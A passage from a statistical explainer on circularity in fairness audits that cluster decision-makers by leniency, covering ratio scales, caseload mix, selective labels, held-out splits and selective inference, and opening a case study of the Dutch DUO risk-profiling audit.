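| Strict, near 50% | 56% | 44% | 0.78 | 1.28 | 12 |
| Lenient, near 90% | 92% | 87.5% | 0.95 | 1.57 | 4.5 |

An auditor will find the lenient cluster fairer when comparing approval ratios, but the strict cluster fairer when comparing rejection ratios. The caseworkers all have the same log-odds gap, so the difference comes entirely from their overall rates, which the auditor used to sort them.

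The choice can determine whether an employer looks suspect under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline. Under the rule, as quoted by Fulcrum (2013), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. At 0.78, the strict cluster falls below this threshold, while the lenient cluster is well above it. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* points out that the rule is not a legal test for establishing discrimination, and that it flags some cases it shouldn't and misses others it should flag. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen criticise algorithmic fairness researchers for treating this threshold as the whole of disparate impact law, which concerns practices that disadvantage a group regardless of intent.

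The rule's official status is now uncertain. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the employment guidelines containing it adopt an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines, for its review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the commission projected final action in November 2026 in its agenda.

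The ratio will probably remain in use after the guidelines are gone, because other rules use it. New York City requires independent audits of automated hiring tools to report the ratio but sets no threshold, and auditors commonly use the four-fifths threshold, as Holistic AI's *Disparate Impact in Bias Audits* explains. The company also showed that a change of scale can easily shift the ratio. Under an early draft of the city's rules, which compared average scores, adding 30 points to every candidate's score raised the ratio from 0.66 to 0.83 without changing anyone's rank.

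James Scanlan, a Washington lawyer, has argued since 1987 that the rarer an outcome is, the larger the relative difference between groups in experiencing it tends to be, and the smaller the relative difference in avoiding it. Scanlan (2014), in *Race and Mortality Revisited*, illustrates this with a test that 80% of an advantaged group and 63% of a disadvantaged group pass. Lowering the pass mark raises the rates to 95% and 87%. The advantaged group's pass rate goes from 27% higher than the disadvantaged group's to 9% higher, but the disadvantaged group's failure rate goes from 1.85 times the advantaged group's to 2.6 times.

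He then compares four imaginary employers hiring for similar jobs from the same labour market:

| Employer | Advantaged group hired | Disadvantaged group hired | Hiring ratio | Rejection ratio | Difference in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.0% | 9.0% | 2.22 | 1.14 | 11.0 | 2.53 |
| B | 40.0% | 22.6% | 1.77 | 1.29 | 17.4 | 2.28 |
| C | 70.0% | 51.0% | 1.37 | 1.63 | 19.0 | 2.24 |
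| D | 80.0% | 63.4% | 1.26 | 1.83 | 16.6 | 2.31 |

Employer A looks worst by the hiring ratio and the odds ratio, D by the rejection ratio, and C by the difference in points. Scanlan generated all four rows from the same two bell curves, half a standard deviation apart, and changed only the hiring cutoff. An auditor who clustered employers by hiring rate could therefore seem to find that selective employers are more biased or less biased, depending on the measure.

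Regulators can draw the wrong conclusion in the same way. Scanlan's *Misunderstanding of Statistics Leads to Misguided Law Enforcement Policies* (Amstat News) argues that US agencies urged mortgage lenders to relax their criteria and then judged them by ratios of rejection rates, which relaxed criteria tend to increase. The lenders that complied most fully would have looked the most discriminatory. Schield's *Statistical Literacy* describes a similar case in St. Paul, Minnesota, where the public schools narrowed the grounds for suspending pupils. Suspension rates fell for both Black and white pupils, but the ratio between the rates rose from 6.2 to 7.6.

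The point also matters in law, because a justified practice can still be unlawful if an equally useful alternative has less disparate impact. The Federalist Society's *Is the Disparate Impact Doctrine Unconstitutionally Vague?* argues that accepted measures of disparate impact will often rank the practices differently.

Scanlan's pattern is a tendency. Thomas and Hettmansperger (2017) prove in *Risk ratios and Scanlan's HRX* that it holds for two bell curves at every cutoff only if their spreads are equal. In one of their counterexamples, the disadvantaged group has a slightly lower average but a spread 10% wider. The wider spread puts more of the group at the top, so the group has the higher selection rate once the cutoff admits fewer than about 16% of people. The two authors add that the pattern often holds over the range that matters in practice.

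Evidence from public health suggests that the overall rate influences ratios without determining them. *Variations in relative health inequalities* (Eikemo, Skalická and Avendano, 2009) compared death rates with the ratio of deaths between less and more educated people, across age groups in ten European populations. The correlation was −0.40, which is moderate and in the direction Scanlan predicts. For self-reported poor health, it was −0.22 overall. It reached −0.67 where at least half of the people reported poor health, and there was no correlation where fewer did. *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* (Houweling, Kunst and colleagues, 2007) found that ratios and differences both vary with the overall level, but some countries kept relative inequality low as mortality fell. An auditor therefore can't dismiss every difference in ratios between clusters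 as an arithmetic effect of their overall rates.

Scanlan's remedy converts each pair of rates into the distance between two bell curves that would produce them. All four employers then score 0.5. He acknowledges that this assumes bell curves, and the assumption affects the result. The strict and lenient clusters above have identical log-odds gaps, but on Scanlan's scale the gap is 0.31 standard deviations in the strict cluster and 0.26 in the lenient one. No scale is neutral, so whether an auditor finds two clusters with different overall rates "equally biased" depends on the scale the auditor chooses.

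Scanlan also rejects the view that choosing between ratios and differences is a value judgment, because an employer cannot be both more biased in selecting people and less biased in rejecting them. This argument is persuasive if the question is how strongly sex influences a decision. But a difference in percentage points is also useful in practice, because it measures how many women miss an approval they would have received at the men's rate. That is about 12 of every 100 women in the strict cluster and 4 or 5 of every 100 in the lenient one, and this difference between the clusters is real whatever its cause.

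Scale distorts an audit more when the clusters' rates are further apart. In version B, where the true rates of the two halves are less than six points apart, a constant log-odds gap of 0.5 would give approval ratios of 0.77 and 0.79, a difference few auditors would remark on. Among New York's immigration judges, whose denial rates vary enormously, almost any comparison of ratios between the harshest and most lenient judges would mostly reflect scale.

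Shared noise and scale also push the group gap, measured in percentage points, in the same direction. If the log-odds gap is constant, a rise in a caseworker's true overall rate changes the true gap in proportion to m(1 − m) − w(1 − w), the same expression that governs the noise. In Cook County, harsher judges had wider racial gaps, with a reported coefficient of 0.3. Shared noise would account for only about 0.003 of that coefficient and scale for about 0.06, so neither explains most of it.

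### Caseload mix

Two officers each approve 60% of men and 40% of women. Men make up 80% of the first officer's caseload and 20% of the second's. The first therefore approves 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56% of all cases and the second 44%. The auditor will label the first lenient and the second strict, even though the 12-point difference comes entirely from who applied to each officer.

Both officers have a group gap of 20 points, so comparing the clusters on that gap causes no problem here. The circularity appears if the auditor compares which applicants the clusters handle. The strict cluster handles mostly women, and its officers look tough because the office sends them women, whom every officer approves less often. The auditor could wrongly conclude that the office sends women to its toughest officers.

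Case mix can also create a false difference in the group gap when officers receive different kinds of cases. Suppose all officers approve 90% of complete applications from both men and women, but approve 50% of incomplete applications from men and 30% of those from women. Each officer sees equal numbers of men and women. An officer with 80% complete applications will approve 80% of cases and have a group gap of 4 points. An officer with 20% complete applications will approve 50% of cases and have a gap of 16 points. The auditor will report that strict officers are four times as unequal, even though every officer would have had the same probability of approving any given application.

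Random assignment largely prevents this. If half of the applicants are men and each officer receives 100 applicants at random, the number of men per officer has a standard deviation of 5. At approval rates of 60% and 40%, a difference of 5 men changes an officer's overall rate by about one point, not 12.

Without random assignment, the usual fix is to standardise. The auditor calculates each officer's approval rates for men and for women, then combines them using the same weights for every officer. But the choice of weights can reintroduce shared noise. Suppose 60 identical officers approve half of all applicants, and each sees 80 men and 20 women. Equal weights give the 20 women as much influence on the standardised rate as the 80 men, even though the approval rate for women is much noisier. An officer who happens to approve many women will therefore look lenient and also seem to favour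 women. If the auditor splits the officers at the median standardised rate, the gap between women's and men's approval rates will differ by 12 points between the two groups of officers, even though all the officers are identical. Weights of 80% for men and 20% for women, which match the office's mix of applicants, avoid the problem.

Standardising can also adjust only for recorded characteristics. If nobody noted which applications were incomplete, the auditor cannot tell strict officers from officers with difficult cases, no matter how many decisions the office has kept.

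### Outcomes that only a release can reveal

Many audits look at what happened after the decision. Bail judges are supposed to release people who will stay out of trouble before trial, so an audit might compare the share of released defendants whom the police later rearrest. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome, or label, exists only for people the decision-maker selected.

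Suppose defendants' chances of committing misconduct if released are spread evenly from 0% to 40%, and all judges rank defendants perfectly by risk. A strict judge releases the safest half, whose risks run from 0% to 20% and average 10%. A lenient judge releases the safest 90%, whose risks run up to 36% and average 18%. The misconduct rate among released defendants will be almost twice as high in the lenient cluster, although its judges are just as good at assessing risk and no more biased. For the same reason, a lender that approves more applicants will have a higher default rate among its borrowers.

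The problem extends to comparisons between demographic groups. In 1957, the economist Gary Becker proposed detecting bias from the results of decisions, an approach known as the outcome test. If judges hold white and Black defendants to the same standard, the riskiest people they release, called marginal defendants, should be equally risky in both groups. If judges hold Black defendants to a stricter standard, marginal white defendants will have a higher rate of misconduct than marginal Black defendants.

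Auditors can usually measure only the average misconduct rate of released defendants, not the rate of the marginal ones. Suppose a biased judge releases white defendants with risks up to 20% but Black defendants with risks only up to 12%. If the risks of those released are spread evenly from 0% to 20% among white defendants and from 8% to 12% among Black defendants, both groups will have a misconduct rate of 10%. An auditor comparing these averages would find no bias. The same comparison can make a fair judge look biased if one group contains more people who are just safe enough to release.

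Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2017), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, used differences in leniency between judges to observe the margin. In Miami and Philadelphia, defendants are assigned to bail judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see comparable people. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 white defendants and a lenient one releases 70. The ten extra releases are the marginal cases, on whom the two judges disagree. Subtracting the number of rearrests among the strict judge's 100 defendants from the number among the lenient judge's 100, then dividing by ten, gives the effect of releasing a marginal white defendant on rearrests. Under the outcome test, the difference between this figure and the same figure for Black defendants measures bias.

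The May 2017 draft, with 177 judges, put that difference at 18.0 percentage points. In a later draft, Arnold and colleagues estimated that release raised the chance of rearrest by 24.6 points for marginal white defendants and by 4.9 points for marginal Black defendants, a gap of 19.8. On those figures, if the judges had released ten more marginal Black defendants and ten fewer marginal white defendants, about two fewer people would have been rearrested.

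An ordinary comparison of average outcomes did not detect this. It showed no bias against Black defendants in the first draft and, if anything, bias against white defendants in the later one. Arnold and colleagues also applied two earlier outcome tests, which economists had designed for police searches, to the bail data and found no bias. One test assumes that drivers respond to the risk of a search until everyone of the same race is equally likely to carry contraband, which makes the average and marginal driver alike. The other checks whether the ranking of white and Black officers changes with the driver's race, and it cannot detect a bias that all officers share.

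The method has its own assumptions. It needs judges at closely spaced levels of leniency across the range. The largest error from this source is estimated at 0.5 points in one draft and 1.1 in the other, which is small compared with the estimated gap. The method must also give each part of the range the same weight for white and Black defendants. Finally, the subtraction isolates marginal cases only if the lenient judge releases nearly everyone the strict judge would release, plus others. If the two judges consider different kinds of defendant risky, the extra releases are a mixture that is harder to interpret.

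The overall gap is also better established than its details. When violent, drug and property crimes were tested separately, the p-values were 0.079, 0.171 and 0.054. Arnold and colleagues attribute the bias to inaccurate stereotypes about risk, not hostility, partly because Black and white judges showed similar bias. But they describe the confidence intervals for that comparison as extremely large, so the comparison can't rule out much. Their finding that inexperienced judges were more biased fits the stereotype explanation better.

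Using leniency in this way is not circular, because the difference in release rates is used to make the comparison and is not itself the finding. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) also deliberately group judges by leniency, to compare judges with algorithms. In outline, they start with the defendants whom lenient judges released, whose outcomes are known. If those judges released 90 of every 100 defendants, the algorithm can pick the 40 riskiest of the 90 to detain. Researchers can then compare the remaining 50 with the 50 whom strict judges released from a similar hundred. If fewer of the algorithm's 50 commit misconduct, it has ranked risk better than the strict judges. According to Arnold and colleagues, Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm that did not use race could reduce crime, jail populations and racial disparities at once.

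The groups must still reflect real leniency. If judges have few cases each, some will be placed in the lenient group because they received unusually safe defendants by chance, and the groups will no longer be comparable. Full-time bail judges in Philadelphia hear an average of 6,239 cases a year, which limits the sampling noise in a release rate to about 0.6 percentage points. For a part-time judge in Miami with 300 cases, the noise could be nearly 3 points.

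### What more data removes

Shared noise always shrinks as caseloads grow. In the office that approves 50% of men and 20% of women, the false difference in group gap falls from 3.2 points with 100 cases per caseworker to 1.6 with 400. If the caseworkers' true overall rates also vary by 5 points, it falls faster, from about 2.1 points to about 0.7. Adding more caseworkers with the same caseload does not reduce the false difference.

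More data also reduces chance differences in caseload mix, but if the office routes incomplete applications to certain officers, another year of data will reflect the same routing. The remedy is to compare similar cases or change how the office assigns them.

Even unlimited data would not remove the problems of scale and selective labels. Two clusters with true approval rates near 50% and 90% will have different approval ratios if their log-odds gaps are equal, so the auditor has to choose a scale and justify it. Lenient judges will still release riskier people, which can raise misconduct among those released even when cases are randomly assigned. Random assignment does make the judges' defendants comparable, which allowed Arnold, Dobbie and Yang to study marginal cases and, later, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull to estimate the risk of detained defendants.

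## Do held-out cases remove the circularity?

Held-out cases remove the part of the circularity that comes from sampling noise, because the luck that makes a caseworker look strict in one set of cases does not carry over to another. The auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Split each decision-maker's cases into two parts.
2. Form the clusters using only the first part.
3. Freeze the membership, so that a caseworker who landed in the strict cluster stays there whatever the second part shows.
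4. Measure the difference between the clusters on the second part only.
5. Calculate the uncertainty from one held-out figure per decision-maker, not from the pooled cases.

Splitting the decision-makers instead of the cases does not remove the circularity. Suppose an auditor sets aside 30 of the 60 caseworkers, finds that the other 30 have a median approval rate of 50%, and uses that rate as the cut-off to sort the 30 who were set aside. The sorting still uses those caseworkers' own rates, so the full 8-point gap returns in version A. Neufeld and colleagues note in their review that this point still confuses researchers.

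### The example, split in half

A 50/50 split leaves 50 cases per caseworker for clustering and 50 for measuring. The noise in a caseworker's rate in each half has a standard deviation of √(0.25/50), or 7.1 percentage points. In version A, the strict and lenient clusters will differ by about 2 × 0.80 × 7.1 = 11.3 points in the clustering cases, but the expected gap in the held-out cases is zero. The held-out gap has a standard error of 7.1 × √(2/30) = 1.8 points, and in about half of audits the "strict" caseworkers will be the more generous ones. The t-test on caseworkers' rates gave a t value of about 10 when the auditor sorted and tested on the same cases. On held-out cases, it raises a false alarm in about 5% of audits, which is the intended rate.

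In version B, the variance of the rates in each half is 25 + 50 = 75, so their standard deviation is 8.7 points and the gap in the clustering cases is 13.8 points. A rate based on 50 cases has a reliability of 25/75, or one third, so the held-out gap is a third of 13.8, or 4.6 points. If the auditor could sort the caseworkers by their true rates, the gap would be 8.0 points.

The 4.6 points are an unbiased estimate of the gap between these two clusters as labelled. An applicant whose file goes to a random member of the lenient cluster has, on average, a 4.6-point better chance than one whose file goes to a random member of the strict cluster. But 50 cases are too few to sort caseworkers well, and about 18 of the 60 end up on the wrong side of the median. Each cluster therefore mixes strict and lenient caseworkers, which brings the two averages closer together, so the estimate understates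 the gap between caseworkers who are actually strict and those who are actually lenient.

The auditor can estimate the larger figure from the two gaps. If T is the variance of the true rates and N the variance of the noise in each half, then

gap in clustering cases = 1.6 × √(T + N)

held-out gap = 1.6 × T/√(T + N)

Multiplying the two gaps cancels the noise and leaves 1.6² × T, the square of the gap under perfect sorting. In version B, this gives an estimated gap of √(13.8 × 4.6) = 8.0. The estimate assumes bell curves and is no more precise than the held-out gap used to calculate it.

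The 100 cases can also be split unevenly. The table shows the results that uneven splits would give in version B, with gaps and standard errors in percentage points.

| Cases for clustering / held out | Caseworkers on the wrong side | Gap in clustering cases | Held-out gap | Standard error of held-out gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 75 | 35% | 17.8 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 50 / 50 | 30% | 13.8 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
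| 75 / 25 | 27% | 12.2 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| 90 / 10 | 26% | 11.6 | 5.5 | 4.2 |

Using more cases for clustering gives better clusters but leaves fewer cases to measure them with. The even split has the largest gap relative to its standard error, but a test at the 5% level still detects the difference only about 56% of the time. The variance test on all 100 cases detects it about 98% of the time. An auditor who only wants to know whether the caseworkers differ should therefore use the variance test. The split is for estimating how much particular clusters differ.

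Splitting the cases also prevents noise shared by the two measures from creating a false difference in the second. In the office that approves 50% of men and 20% of women, sorting identical caseworkers by overall approval rate made their gaps between men's and women's approval rates appear to differ by 3.2 points. On held-out cases, the expected difference is zero. But with only 25 men and 25 women held out per caseworker, the standard error of that difference is 3.3 points, so the auditor would probably miss a real difference of 3.2 points.

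### Whose uncertainty?

Some specialists would object to step 5. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025), a manual for studies that exploit differences between judges or patent examiners, argues that there is no reason to group cases by examiner in the standard errors when an office assigns each case independently. It builds on the rule in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) that cases should be grouped if the sampling or assignment was done in groups.

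Under that rule, the right standard error for an audit depends on which caseworkers the finding is about. If it concerns only these 60, and cases reach them independently at random, the only uncertainty comes from the held-out cases, and the standard error in version B is 1.8 points. If it concerns strict caseworkers in general, the 60 are a sample, and the standard error rises to 2.2 points because another 60 would have had different true rates. The choice matters more with large caseloads. With 2,500 cases each, the standard errors would be 0.4 and 0.9 points. Most readers will assume the finding applies to strict caseworkers in general, so the larger standard error is safer.

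### Random, chronological and repeated splits

A random split puts cases from the same weeks in both parts, so it shows whether the clusters differed during the audit period. With a chronological split, the auditor clusters on, say, the first six months and measures on the next six, which also tests the claim that strict caseworkers stay strict on new cases. If the true rates in the two periods had a correlation of 0.8, the held-out gap in version B would be 3.7 points instead of 4.6.

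A chronological split loses every caseworker who left the office between the two periods, and if managers changed how they route files, the caseworkers will seem to have changed. Comparing a chronological split with a random one is often more informative than using either alone, because a gap that appears in the random split but not in the chronological one was probably temporary.

The results of a single random split also depend on the draw. Two random splits of the same data would put about 16 of the 60 caseworkers in different clusters in version B, and about 20 in version A. That may be tolerable when the clusters are anonymous, but it is hard to defend to a caseworker the auditor has called strict. The measured gap varies too. An auditor who tries 20 splits of version A and reports the widest gap will typically report nearly 3 points, so the auditor should choose the split before looking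 at any results.

Cross-fitting uses every case for both clustering and measurement, but never for both at once. The auditor clusters on the first half of the cases and measures the gap on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two gaps. The expected results are still zero in version A and 4.6 points in version B. In version A, averaging lowers the standard error only from 1.8 points to about 1.65, whereas two independent estimates would lower it to 1.3. The two gaps have a correlation of about 0.64 because both are large when the same caseworkers happen to have high rates in both halves. An auditor who treats them as independent will raise a false alarm in about one audit in eight. It is safer to resample whole decision-makers, keeping each one's two halves together, and repeat the entire procedure on each resample.

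Averaging over a great many random splits helps more. It brings the standard error down to about 1.0 point in version A and 1.4 in version B. With enough splits, the average settles at approximately

1.6 × (S² − V)/√(S² + V)

where S² is the variance of the rates across caseworkers in all 100 cases, and V is the sampling variance, here 25. The numerator is the corrected variance of Lum, Zhang and Bower. Repeated splitting therefore ends up using the same evidence as the variance test, expressed as a gap between clusters.

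Geneticists use repeated splits to find genes that differ between clusters of cells. *False Discovery Rate Control via Data Splitting for Testing-after-Clustering* (Wang, Lin and Zhao, 2024) proposes dividing the cells in two, clustering each half separately, and looking for genes that differ in the same direction in both. A gene that differs only by chance is as likely to differ in opposite directions as in the same direction, so the number of genes with strong differences in opposite directions estimates how many of the strong matches are false. The paper recommends many splits because a single one loses power and can give unstable results.

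The method would suit an auditor who clusters on many measures and wants to know which ones matter. The auditor would have to watch for labels that swap between halves, so that cluster 1 in one half corresponds to cluster 2 in the other. Wang and colleagues correct for this by checking whether the measures as a whole point in opposite directions. The method does not help with a single sorting rate, because the strict cluster has the lower rate in both halves by construction.

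### Leave-one-out leniency

Economists who study judges have the same problem for a different reason. They use differences in leniency to estimate what a decision does to the person it concerns, as Arnold, Dobbie and Yang did with bail. Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, a practitioner's guide, count at least 136 studies of this type. More than 90% of the studies they surveyed leave the case at hand out of the judge's score:

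leave-one-out leniency = (judge's approvals − this case's outcome)/(judge's cases − 1)

The outcome is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. If a judge's leniency score includes the applicant's own outcome, an applicant with a strong case makes the judge look more lenient, so the score partly reflects the strength of the case. With many judges and few cases each, this brings back the bias the researchers wanted to avoid.

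As a rule of thumb, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the returning bias is roughly the original bias divided by the F statistic, which compares the variation between judges with the variation expected by chance. In version B, F is about 50/25 = 2, so about half of the bias would remain. They also reanalysed 32,514 first-time patent applications by US startups. Scores that included the applicant's own case gave estimates between those of a naive comparison and their preferred leave-one-out method. The standard errors were a third to a quarter as large, which they attribute to the same flaw, not to real precision.

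Researchers often subtract the office's average from each judge's leave-one-out score, to compare judges only with their colleagues, but this can accidentally bring the left-out case back in. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show that the leave-one-out scores in an office average out to its overall approval rate, which includes the case. An approval therefore raises the average and lowers the case's own relative score, which usually biases the result in the opposite direction. With many small offices, this bias can be as large as the one that leaving the case out was meant to remove. They instead leave the case out of the whole estimate of the judge's leniency relative to colleagues, including the office average.

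An auditor could use the leave-one-out score to form clusters, but some caseworkers would end up in both. Suppose the cut-off is 50%. A caseworker with exactly 50 approvals in 100 cases has a score of 49/99 for each approved case and 50/99 for each rejected one, so the approved cases go in the strict cluster and the rejected ones in the lenient cluster. In version A, about five of the 60 caseworkers will have exactly 50 approvals, and their cases cancel the whole 8-point gap that the others create. The result is right on average, but "strict" no longer refers to a fixed set of people. For an audit that describes people, a split that keeps each caseworker in one cluster is easier to explain.

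### Keeping all the cases

With selective inference, the auditor uses every case both to form the clusters and to compare them, and corrects the test instead of splitting the data. An ordinary test of version A treats the two groups as fixed in advance, and identical caseworkers would almost never show an 8-point gap between such groups. A selective test counts only the possible datasets that would have led to the same clusters. Nearly all of those show a gap of about 8 points, so the observed gap is unsurprising.

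Hivert and colleagues describe the calculation as moving the two clusters closer together or further apart and rerunning the clustering each time. If the clustering finds the same clusters even when they are much closer together, they are well separated and the p-value is small. If it finds them only when they are at least as far apart as in the data, the gap is no evidence of a real difference.

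This leaves the test with little information when the auditor cuts a single rate at the median. In version A, the 30th and 31st caseworkers typically have rates about 0.2 points apart. Moving the two clusters together by more than that makes them overlap, and the median cut then produces different clusters. The p-value therefore depends almost entirely on how wide the gap at the cut happens to be. In a bell-curve approximation that ignores ties, the test has the correct 5% rate of false alarms in version A but detects the differences in version B only about 22% of the time. An even split detects them more than twice as often. Selective inference is more useful when decision-makers fall into separate groups with few between them.

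It also works poorly when the compared clusters are not neighbours. If an auditor forms quintiles and compares the strictest with the most lenient, the outer two cannot be moved together because three groups lie between them. Hivert and colleagues suggest testing each neighbouring pair and combining the p-values. Yun and He (2024), in *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering*, test several pairs at once. They warn that choosing the pair after seeing the clusters is a further selection that needs its own correction.

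In the simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, k-means divided 200 observations, with 20 measurements each, into two clusters. Ordinary 90% intervals contained the truth 37%, 86% or 91% of the time, depending on the strength of the signal. For the 86% figure, they raised 80 of the observations by two standard deviations on five of the measurements, and for the 91% figure, by four standard deviations. Caseworkers in version B form no separate groups, so an auditor there should not count on coverage of 86% or 91%.

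In their review, Neufeld and colleagues also argue that an interval's stated coverage should hold for whichever selection the data produced, which they call a conditional guarantee. An interval may contain the truth 90% of the time across all possible audits, yet miss it far more often in those that happened to produce misleading clusters. They illustrate this with a simulated contest in which one candidate has a real effect and the others have none. A standard correction for multiple comparisons gave intervals that contained the winner's true effect 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate won. In the other 19% of those cases, the analyst would be wrong about both the winner and the size of its effect.

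This seems the right standard for an audit, because an office acts on the one set of clusters in the report and never sees the others. Splitting meets it automatically, since the held-out cases had no part in forming the clusters. Full selective inference also meets it, but its intervals can be extremely wide when slightly different data would have produced different clusters. Neufeld and colleagues accept that this standard can leave almost no power, and that an average guarantee may then be more realistic. One compromise is to add a little random noise before selecting and then use all the data for the estimate. In their simulations this gave narrower intervals than splitting for selections of the same quality, but the mathematics must be worked out separately for each selection rule.

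### Splitting a total instead of a list of cases

Ordinary splitting needs a list of individual cases, and an auditor may have only totals. Data thinning divides a single number into two independent parts that add up to the original (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, 2023). If a caseworker approved 45 of 100 applications, the computer draws the first part from a hypergeometric distribution, which describes how many approvals turn up among 50 of those files picked at random. The draw might give 21, leaving 24 for the other 50 files. Thinning approval counts therefore amounts to splitting cases. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) shows that thinning and ordinary splitting are special cases of one principle.

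An auditor could apply this to published tables such as TRAC's, which give each judge's number of cases and denial rate. But these totals don't show which cases came first or which belonged together, so the auditor couldn't split the cases chronologically.

Thinning is riskier when the auditor has only an adjusted rate for each decision-maker, for example from a regression. The auditor then has to add artificial noise to split each rate into two parts, and the parts are independent only if the auditor knows how noisy the original rates were. If the noise in version A has a standard deviation of 5 points but the auditor assumes 4, the two parts will be positively correlated, and identical caseworkers will show a held-out gap of about 2.2 points. In their review, Neufeld and colleagues had a similar problem when they thinned gene counts from a single type of cell. They still got too many small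 p-values, probably because the counts did not follow the assumed distribution.

### What no split repairs

Splitting the cases removes only the differences that appear in one half and not the other. The effects of caseload mix and scale appear in both halves, so the held-out comparison still includes them.

Dependence between cases is more dangerous, because it can make pure noise show up again in the held-out cases. Suppose all the applicants in version A are couples, and the same caseworker handles both partners and always gives them the same decision. Each caseworker then makes only 50 separate decisions in 100 cases. A random split of the cases separates about half of the couples, so the same lucky decision often counts in both halves. The held-out gap will be about 4.7 points, almost exactly what the auditor would find in version B, although the caseworkers are identical. Keeping each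 couple in the same half brings the expected gap back to zero. Chyn and colleagues similarly advise leaving out the whole batch when calculating leniency scores if cases reach a judge in batches or shifts. Both methods work only if the records show which cases belong together.

Choices the auditor makes using all the data can also produce a held-out gap from noise alone. Suppose an office records ten unrelated outcomes, each occurring in about half of all cases, and all caseworkers have the same underlying rate for each outcome. The auditor looks at the full year, picks the outcome on which the caseworkers vary most, and then splits the cases. The expected held-out gap is about 1.5 points instead of zero, because this choice favors an outcome on which the caseworkers differed by chance in the same direction in both halves. Using the full data to choose the number of clusters or the minimum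 caseload carries the same risk.

Neufeld and colleagues chose which 1,000 genes to analyse before thinning the data, and acknowledge that this was mild double dipping. Selective inference has the same problem, because it corrects only for the steps that its mathematics covers. *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) extends it to clusters formed after a neural network has compressed the data, but the guarantee fails if the network was trained on the same data. An auditor who splits cases can avoid these problems by making every data-dependent choice on the clustering half and looking at the held-out half only once.

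## What did a Dutch audit find when it clustered on the disparity it sought?

Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO used a scoring rule to pick out students who might be claiming a grant for living away from home while living with their parents. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, used clustering to test the rule for bias. They clustered students rather than decision-makers because the rule was the only decision-maker they were auditing. They then compared the clusters' outcome rates, here the share of students whom DUO rated high risk. As with clusters of caseworkers, this comparison is circular if the way the clusters were formed helped to produce the difference in rates.

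Auditors cluster people in this way when they lack data on characteristics such as ethnicity or religion, which European privacy law restricts. They look for any group with an unusually high rate instead of comparing known demographic groups. The DUO audit is a rare case in which auditors could check the clusters against official statistics on migration background.

### How DUO scored students

The rule multiplied two numbers:

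risk score = education factor × (points for distance and age + record adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for lower vocational students, 1.1 for higher vocational students, 1.0 for students in higher professional education and 0.8 for university students. The points ranged from 5 for students aged 25 or older who lived more than 50 km from their parents to 120 for students aged 15 to 18 who shared a postcode with their parents. The record adjustment added as many as 30 points for some students over 20, depending on the ages in DUO's and the municipality's records.

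DUO rated students high risk if they scored 60 or more. A 21-year-old living 7 km from their parents got 55 points before the adjustment for education. The adjustment raised the score to 66 for a student in lower vocational education, making them high risk, and lowered it to 44 for a university student.

More than 350,000 students received a score, and DUO staff then chose whom to investigate, mostly from the higher-risk categories. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage, and announced a €61 million compensation plan.

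### How bias-aware clustering works

Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya (2021), in *Bias-Aware Hierarchical Clustering for detecting the discriminated groups of users*, designed the method for recommender systems, to find users whom a system serves badly. Holstege and colleagues adapted it as follows:

1. Put everyone in one cluster and choose a bias measure, such as 1 for a student rated high risk and 0 for any other.
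2. Pick the cluster in which the measure has the largest standard deviation, skipping any cluster already tried.
3. Split that cluster in two by people's characteristics, using k-means for numbers or k-modes for categories. K-modes describes each cluster by its most common categories and puts each person in the cluster with the fewest mismatches.
4. Keep the split if both new clusters reach a minimum size and at least one has an average bias no lower than the old cluster's.
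5. Repeat for a set number of rounds.

They also added a rule that assigns anyone not in the original data to the cluster with the nearest centre. Without such a rule, auditors could not test the clusters on held-out people.

The bias measure has less influence on the clusters than the method's name suggests. The condition on average bias in step 4 is always met, because the old cluster's average is a weighted average of the two new ones, so at least one of them must be as high or higher. The order of the splits doesn't matter either if the method runs long enough to try every cluster, because each split depends only on the characteristics of the people in that cluster. Holstege and colleagues required at least 5,000 students per cluster and allowed 1,000 rounds, which is more than enough. If their software follows the published procedure, the bias measure affected the DUO clusters only through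 the minimum size. They chose that minimum from four options by comparing how much the bias measure varied between clusters with how much it varied within them.

Noise can also enter after the clustering, when an auditor ranks the finished clusters by the bias measure and highlights the worst one.

Other versions of the method give the measure a larger role. The City of Amsterdam added an algorithm's errors to the characteristics used for clustering and gave them extra weight. It warned that too much weight produces clusters of people whose only common feature is that the algorithm got them all wrong or all right. Such clusters would have error rates near 100% and 0% whatever the algorithm did. *LOGAN* (2020) goes further by making bias part of the quantity that the clustering is designed to maximise.

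The city preferred k-means partly because it found the highest bias in three of four datasets. Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya similarly cite as an advantage that their method detects more severe disparities than other clustering methods. But a method that fits noise will also find larger disparities, so the size of the disparity is a good criterion only if the auditor measures it on people held out from the clustering.

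### What the simulations found

Holstege and colleagues tested the method in 1,000 simulations on artificial data. Each dataset had 1,000 people in five true groups, with two characteristics per person and a bias measure that varied randomly. In one scenario, the measure had the same average in every group. In the other, the average rose in equal steps across the groups, from −1 to 1.

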